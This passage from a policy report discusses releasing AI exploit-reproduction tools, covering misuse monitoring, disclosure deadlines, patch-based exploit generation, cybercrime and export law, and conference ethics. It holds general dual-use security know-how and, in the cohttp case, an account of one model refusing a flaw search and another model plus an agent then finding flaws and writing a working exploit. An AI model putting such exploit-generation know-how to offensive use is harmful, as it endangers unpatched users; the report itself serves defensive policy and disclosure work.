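A developer should decide before release what would lead to tighter limits and who may impose them. The clearest sign of misuse would be material from the release in an attacker's files. Investigators sometimes recover such files, as they did in the PaperCut case. They need a way to reach the tool's developer, so it is worth publishing a contact address with the release.

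A failed patch is another reason to remove an exploit. Wang, Shi and colleagues moved 18 CyberGym entries to a later version of the software after learning that the original patches were incomplete. The developer of an exploit collection could regularly test its exploits against the current version of the software, remove any that work, and tell the maintainers. A rise in attacks on flaws whose first public exploit came from the collection would also justify removing exploits, even before anyone had proved that the collection contributed to the attacks.

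A tool can become more capable when the AI model it runs on improves, even if its code stays the same. Su and colleagues designed TracExp to work with different models and expect its success rate to rise as those models improve. With models from 2025, CVE-GENIE reproduced only 6 of 34 flaws in desktop applications. If a new open-weight model raised that to 25, the original assessment would understate what the tool could do. Developers should repeat their tests when a stronger open-weight model is released and check whether the tool can now reproduce flaws that it could not before.

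The operator of a hosted service can find most warning signs of misuse in its logs. A customer may submit programs that belong to many unrelated owners, ask for exploits after the reports it needed are complete, or suddenly use the service far more than before. None of these proves misuse, since a busy auditing firm might do all three, but each is a good reason to question the customer and suspend the account if the answers are poor.

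A developer's options after release depend on what it released and to whom. The operator of a service can cut off access within minutes. Someone who has published exploits can delete them from the official page, which stops casual users but not those who already have copies. If the collection keeps growing, as TxRay's does, its maintainers have a more useful option: they can leave the old entries in place and put new ones behind a delay or a check. A developer that has released open weights can change the terms only for its next model.

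## Timing publication and meeting legal and professional rules

After deciding what to release, a developer has to choose when. Security researchers have an established procedure for flaws without a fix, but they agree much less about how long to hold back an exploit once a fix exists, which is the usual situation with a reproduction tool. The developer must also check criminal law, export controls, and the rules of the website hosting the code and the conference publishing the paper.

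### How long researchers wait

The OCaml security team, which handles reports about the OCaml programming language and its packages, follows fairly typical steps. It answers a private report within three working days. One member then checks whether the flaw is real, contacts the package's maintainers, applies for a CVE number and works out which versions are affected. The person who reported the flaw, the team and the maintainers then discuss an embargo, usually of 90 days.

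Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, also uses a 90-day deadline. Google's researchers had earlier let software makers choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). By July 2025, software makers had fixed 95.5 per cent of 2,131 flaws within the deadline.

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November 2026 that Project Zero now publishes the details of a vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. Previously, if a fix came within the 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing so that users could install it. The limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

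Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a shorter limit of seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. The team also publishes early if the software maker asks it to or someone else has already published the details. It can delay publication to prevent very widespread harm, but has done so only five times in 12 years.

The new rule does not always shorten the time users have to install a fix. The table gives the number of days between the fix and the details:

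| Fix comes out on | Old rule | 90-day rule | 60-day rule | 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| day 20 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| day 47 | 30 | 43 | 13 | details 17 days before the fix |
| day 90 | 30 | 0 | details 30 days before the fix | details 60 days before the fix |

Users now have more than twice as long to install a fix before the flaw's details are published if the software maker releases it in 20 days, but they have no time if the maker takes the full 90 days.

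Silvanovich dropped the extra 30 days because AI models let attackers work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. She treats the time between a patch and an exploit as zero, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model". On that assumption, delaying publication after the fix protects few people and may give users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

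Software makers told Project Zero that immediately shortening its deadline could leave unfixed flaws open to attackers. The change might also lead them to put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones from other people, and companies that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in stages.

A case from August 2026 shows how hard the last stage could be. The security company Wiz found flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites, that let anyone run code on sites built with Drupal or WordPress. According to the intended timetable, quoted by Willison, Wiz confirmed an attack on Drupal one day after finding the first flaw and reported to PHP's developers on 24 August. The developers acknowledged the report on 21 September, and the fixed versions were due on 21 October. The 58 days from report to fix would just meet a 60-day limit.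 Under a 30-day limit, the details would have come out two days after the acknowledgement.

### What a fix gave away in 2008

Researchers knew long before AI agents that a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that software could generate exploits from a fix automatically. Many flaws exist because a program accepts input it should reject, and the fix adds the missing check. Their system compared the program before and after the fix, found the new check and calculated an input that would fail it. It then ran that input on the old version to see whether it triggered the flaw.

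The system succeeded on all five Microsoft programs tested, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. At least one of the flaws had no public exploit. No single method of analysis worked for all five programs, and the system handled only fixes that worked by adding a check.

Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called the paper by Brumley and colleagues overstated, because its results were not working exploits and it automated only one of many steps. The objection is right by the definitions used in this report. Brumley's team counted any input that broke a safety rule as an exploit, and several of their first results only crashed the program, so most were closer to proofs of concept. General models have since automated much of the remaining work, as the Anthropic tests on Firefox and Windows show.

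What worried Brumley and colleagues most was that users receive patches at different times. Windows Update took about 24 hours to hear from 80 per cent of the computers in one study, so someone who got the patch early could attack the rest. They suggested three ways to reduce that advantage:

- **Disguise the patch.** The software maker could bury the important change among many others. Nobody knows how much disguise would be enough, and it might slow the program down.
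- **Encrypt the patch.** The software maker could send out a locked patch over several days and then publish a short key, so that everyone could install it at once. Computers that were offline would miss the key. Users would also have to wait for a fix they had already received, even if a few attackers were already using the flaw.
- **Let users pass it on.** Computers could send the patch to one another, which might be quicker than downloading it from the maker. It might still be too slow, and it would not reach computers that were offline.

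Encryption seems the best of these options for commercial software because attackers would learn nothing while the patch was being distributed. It would not help an open-source project that develops its fixes in public, or a museum that never updates its storeroom computer.

### Ten minutes after a public fix

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a case in which even the time before the fix offered little protection. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a professor at Cambridge and a core maintainer of OCaml, received a private report of a path traversal flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software. Such a flaw can let a visitor reach files outside the folder a site is meant to share. The person who found it had used Claude Fable.

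Before studying the proposed fix, he asked an AI agent to look for problems of the same general kind in the affected code. Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws. His agent also wrote an exploit that worked on a local test server in under a minute. He concluded that, knowing only roughly what the flaw was, he could have attacked sites well before a patch existed.

He then put his fix in a public repository so that more people could review it. Review normally takes a few days, and a release follows within a week or two. About ten minutes after he posted the fix, his own website began receiving requests that matched the flaw. He released the fixed version on 22 August.

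The case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because he had already received the report when he ran his agent and knew which code to give it. Someone who heard only that cohttp had a security problem would have had less information. Automated scanners have also sent path traversal requests to websites for decades, so the timing of the requests to one site doesn't prove that anybody had read his fix. Comparing them with the site's logs from the previous weeks would show how unusual they were.

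Other cases support his point about speed, though the attackers in those cases had a published advisory to work from. Madhavapeddy cites attempts to exploit a flaw in the programming notebook marimo nine hours after its advisory, when no proof of concept was public. Attackers took 20 hours with Langflow, a program for building AI applications.

Willison (2026) found the account "somewhat alarming" and agreed that open-source projects need new procedures, because existing embargoes seem incompatible with such fast discovery. He also quoted Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. The project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three quarters of them contained something worth looking at.

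Craig-Wood also reports that CVE numbers, which used to take two or three days, now take three or four weeks, so he publishes fixes without waiting for them. A reproduction tool that needs a CVE entry, such as CVE-GENIE, could therefore start weeks later than an agent that watches for fixes.

Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, repeats that a rumour alone is enough for an AI agent and quotes both men, but offers no solution. In 2001 he described a danger that grows as more people learn of a flaw. If the two men are right, that danger now starts to grow at the first hint of the flaw.

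That possibility raises a question about Project Zero's practice of announcing the maker, the product and the report date soon after it reports a flaw. Willis (2025) introduced these announcements as a trial, because companies that build products from other firms' components are often slow to pass on fixes. In answers last updated in July 2025, Project Zero argues that knowing a flaw exists somewhere in a large product "isn't materially useful information for an attacker".

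Madhavapeddy's experience doesn't refute this, since he also knew the type of flaw and the code it was in. But the argument is stronger for an operating system than for a small library, where an agent can read all the code. Project Zero kept the announcements in its November policy. Researchers could test the risk by giving agents old versions of programs and telling them only the product's name, then repeating the test and telling them the type of flaw too.

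### What could protect users instead

In a blog post written before the current AI agents, Unangst doubted that embargoes did much for most users. He argued that attackers usually break into a system because its owner missed a patch released last week, and seldom because the owner missed one released that morning. If so, how quickly people install fixes matters more than how long the details stay secret.

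Silvanovich (2026) explains in *How to fix a bug in a fix* why installation is hard to speed up. Someone has to check the report, write the fix and test it. Partners such as mobile networks may have to approve it, and then users have to receive it and often restart their devices. In an emergency, most of the delay comes from testing and delivery. A badly tested update can destroy data or leave a phone unable to start, and people who have had a bad update are less likely to install the next one.

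| Remedy | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Developing fixes in private | Attackers cannot read the fix before its release | Fewer people review it |
| Releasing updates more often | Finished fixes spend less time waiting | Less time for testing, and more restarts |
| Delaying technical details | Attackers who cannot work from the fix have to wait | Defenders have less to test with |
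| Updating automatically | Fewer users forget or postpone the update | A faulty update spreads quickly |
| Switching off a feature remotely | Protection can arrive before the patch | Users lose the feature for a while |
| Removing whole classes of flaw | There are fewer flaws to fix | Rewriting old software takes years |

Private development would have hidden Madhavapeddy's fix from anyone watching the repository. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, he has proposed this himself, along with continuous releases and filters that block attacks before they reach the program. But he had posted the fix publicly because he wanted more reviewers. A small project that works in private may find too few reviewers, and may then release an incomplete patch.

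Xiao and colleagues report that Mozilla moved Firefox's point releases, the small updates between major versions, from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If fixes become public at random times and each goes into the next point release, the average wait falls from about 15 days to three and a half. That would stop an attacker who needs a week to write an exploit, but not one with a model as fast as Mythos Preview, which wrote its first Firefox exploit in under an hour. Mozilla would have to keep fixes out of its public code until shortly before each release to close most of the remaining gap.

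Automatic updates and remote switches work only if the software maker controls the copies people use. In 2019 Apple switched off group calls in FaceTime after a flaw let callers eavesdrop. A company can test such a switch in advance, and the switch reaches users faster than a patch because it requires sending very little data. Madhavapeddy points out that OCaml's developers cannot do this because they do not control the machines that run their software.

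Xiao and colleagues consider removing the flaws themselves a more lasting solution. Developers can rewrite critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors, or add protections that make a whole type of exploit fail. These changes could greatly reduce the supply of browser exploits. They would not have prevented the flaw in cohttp, because OCaml already prevents most memory errors and path traversal is not a memory error.

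Delaying the technical details is the only remedy that a reproduction tool's developer controls directly. Project Zero publishes proof-of-concept code with its reports and argues that attackers almost always need to do substantial further work to use it, while defenders can use it to test fixes and detect attacks. That argument is weaker now that some models can turn a crash into an exploit. It also never applied to complete exploits, and Project Zero accepts that attackers may reuse those quickly.

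A developer should therefore not take the November policy as permission to publish working exploits on the day of a patch. Silvanovich's assumption that attackers need no time after a patch fits a capable attacker with a strong model. It fits other attackers less well, and a finished exploit would help them most. The developer can publish the explanation with the patch and hold the exploit until most users have installed the patch or an equally good exploit is public.

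### Criminal law and the Budapest Convention

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires states that join to make it a crime to produce, sell, distribute or possess a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into computers. The article covers these acts only when the person intends the program to be used for such an offence.

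The second paragraph of the article protects research by excluding tools that people make or share for other purposes, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". A tool that reproduces known flaws on private copies, and whose developers describe it that way, should qualify for this exclusion. It would be harder to defend if its developers added features that are useful only against other people's systems, such as hiding from the victim's security software.

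Each country applies the treaty through its own law, which may be broader. Section 3A of the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit a computer crime. A developer who writes in an ethics section that criminals will probably use the code has documented such a belief, and should get legal advice before releasing the code in the UK.

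### China's rules on vulnerabilities

China's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* took effect in September 2021. Companies must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Article 9 applies to anyone who publishes a flaw, including individual researchers.

Researchers may publish a flaw once a fix is available, and must publish the fix or other protective measures with it. To publish earlier, they must consult the product's maker and report to the authorities, who decide whether to allow it. They may not exaggerate the danger or publish programs made specifically to endanger networks by exploiting flaws. The wording could allow a demonstration meant for defence, but a researcher cannot be sure how officials would classify an exploit generator.

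The article also prohibits giving unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A researcher in China could therefore report an unpublished flaw to the foreign company that makes the software, but might break the rule by showing it to a co-author abroad or to a foreign conference's reviewers. Submitting the flaw to an AI model hosted in another country might raise the same problem. The restriction does not cover flaws that are already public, so most exploit reproduction is unaffected unless a tool accidentally finds a new one.

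### Export controls that favour publication

Just over 40 states coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2013 they extended these controls to software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software". The term covers programs that evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections to take or change data, or to run outside instructions. The controls do not apply to the intrusion software itself. They probably don't cover a tool that only produces crashes, but they might cover one that produces complete exploits.

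In 2017, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident from its export controls. Software in the public domain is also exempt, and the United States has a similar exemption for published software. Most academic work therefore needs no export license.

Export controls can also complicate gated access. A developer who puts an exploit generator online for everyone may need no licence, while one who sends a private copy to a vetted researcher abroad may need one. Running the tool as a service might avoid sending a copy, but countries treat remote access differently. Developers who plan a restricted release should therefore ask an export-control specialist before they choose its form. The work of getting a licence is a poor reason to publish a dangerous tool openly instead.

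### The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates software and connected devices sold in the EU. The reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

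A researcher who reproduces a flaw on their own machine does not trigger these duties, because under the act a flaw counts as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. Researchers may report flaws voluntarily. But if they find signs of a real attack and tell the manufacturer, it has 24 hours to notify officials, who will then know about the flaw as well as the company's staff.

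From December 2027, manufacturers must also publish information about flaws they have fixed. In justified cases, they may delay this until users have had a chance to install the patch. The EU thus allows a version of the extra waiting period that Project Zero has just dropped. A European company agreeing a publication date with researchers may ask for time after the fix, however late the fix comes, whereas Project Zero's schedule gives users only the days left before its set date.

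### GitHub's policy on exploit code

Many researchers publish their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In March 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's proof of concept for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server while attackers were exploiting them. After security researchers complained, GitHub revised its rules that June.

GitHub's revised policy explicitly permits dual-use security research, including exploits. It forbids using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malicious programs to victims. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict access to specific content, usually by requiring a login, with full removal as a last resort. The policy recommends that repository owners clearly describe potentially harmful content and provide a contact for security concerns.

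GitHub's rules would allow most reproduction tools and collections of exploits for patched flaws, but they set only a minimum standard. GitHub does not estimate how much a tool would help attackers before someone publishes it, and requiring a login during an attack does not restrict copies that people have already downloaded.

### When ethics and open science conflict

The Menlo Report has four principles: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest. The last includes transparency about methods and results. A developer who withholds an exploit generator to prevent harm, in line with beneficence, therefore still has to justify being less transparent.

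Since its 2025 edition, USENIX Security, one of the main academic security conferences, has required every paper to discuss ethics and address the conference's open-science policy. Under that policy, authors share their data and code by default and must explain anything they withhold. Most papers can easily satisfy both requirements, but this is harder for a paper that presents an exploit generator, because the code other researchers need to check the result is also the part most useful to an attacker.

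In its recent calls for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy considers telling the software maker 45 to 90 days before publication consistent with authors' ethical duties. Authors can submit a paper before they have told the maker, but they must describe what they have done or plan to do. These dates matter even for a tool that works only on known flaws, because such tools sometimes trigger new ones. An author who discovers a zero-day in the logs a month before the conference may have to remove it from the paper and the data.

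Reviewers can still independently check a tool withheld under an exception to open science. The computing society ACM awards separate badges for artefacts that reviewers have evaluated and for artefacts that are publicly available. Its rules let authors earn the first kind by giving reviewers private access. A conference could also run the tool on its own isolated machines, so reviewers could test it without taking a copy.

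Private review prevents later researchers from rerunning the experiment with a newer model, and a few reviewers may miss mistakes that many readers would find. Authors can reduce these problems by withholding only the exploits that add most to what is already public, and by giving a date for reconsidering the restriction. Reviewers cannot judge a claimed exception unless the author says who can see the material and for how long.

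### A checklist for authors and reviewers

Authors can work through these steps before they submit a paper or release any code:

1. Run every exploit on the latest version of the affected software, and report any that still work to its maintainers.
2. Search the tool's logs for new flaws, and agree disclosure dates that fall before the paper appears.
3. Find out how many users have installed each fix. If there are no figures, assume that many have not.
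4. Check the law on attack tools in each author's country, and ask about export licences before sending a private copy abroad.
5. If any author works in China, check the 2021 rules before sharing an unpublished flaw with anyone except the product's maker.
6. Read the hosting site's policy, describe the harmful content, and give a contact who can respond quickly.
7. List each item the paper withholds, with the reason, the people who may see it, and the date of the next review.

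Reviewers need a shorter list:

1. Compare the claimed benefits with the authors' measurements, and ask for a test against a plain agent if the paper has none.
2. Ask for private access if the withheld material is necessary to check the main result.
3. Check that the disclosure dates come before publication and that the authors tested the patches.
4. Keep exploits on isolated machines, and delete them when the review ends.
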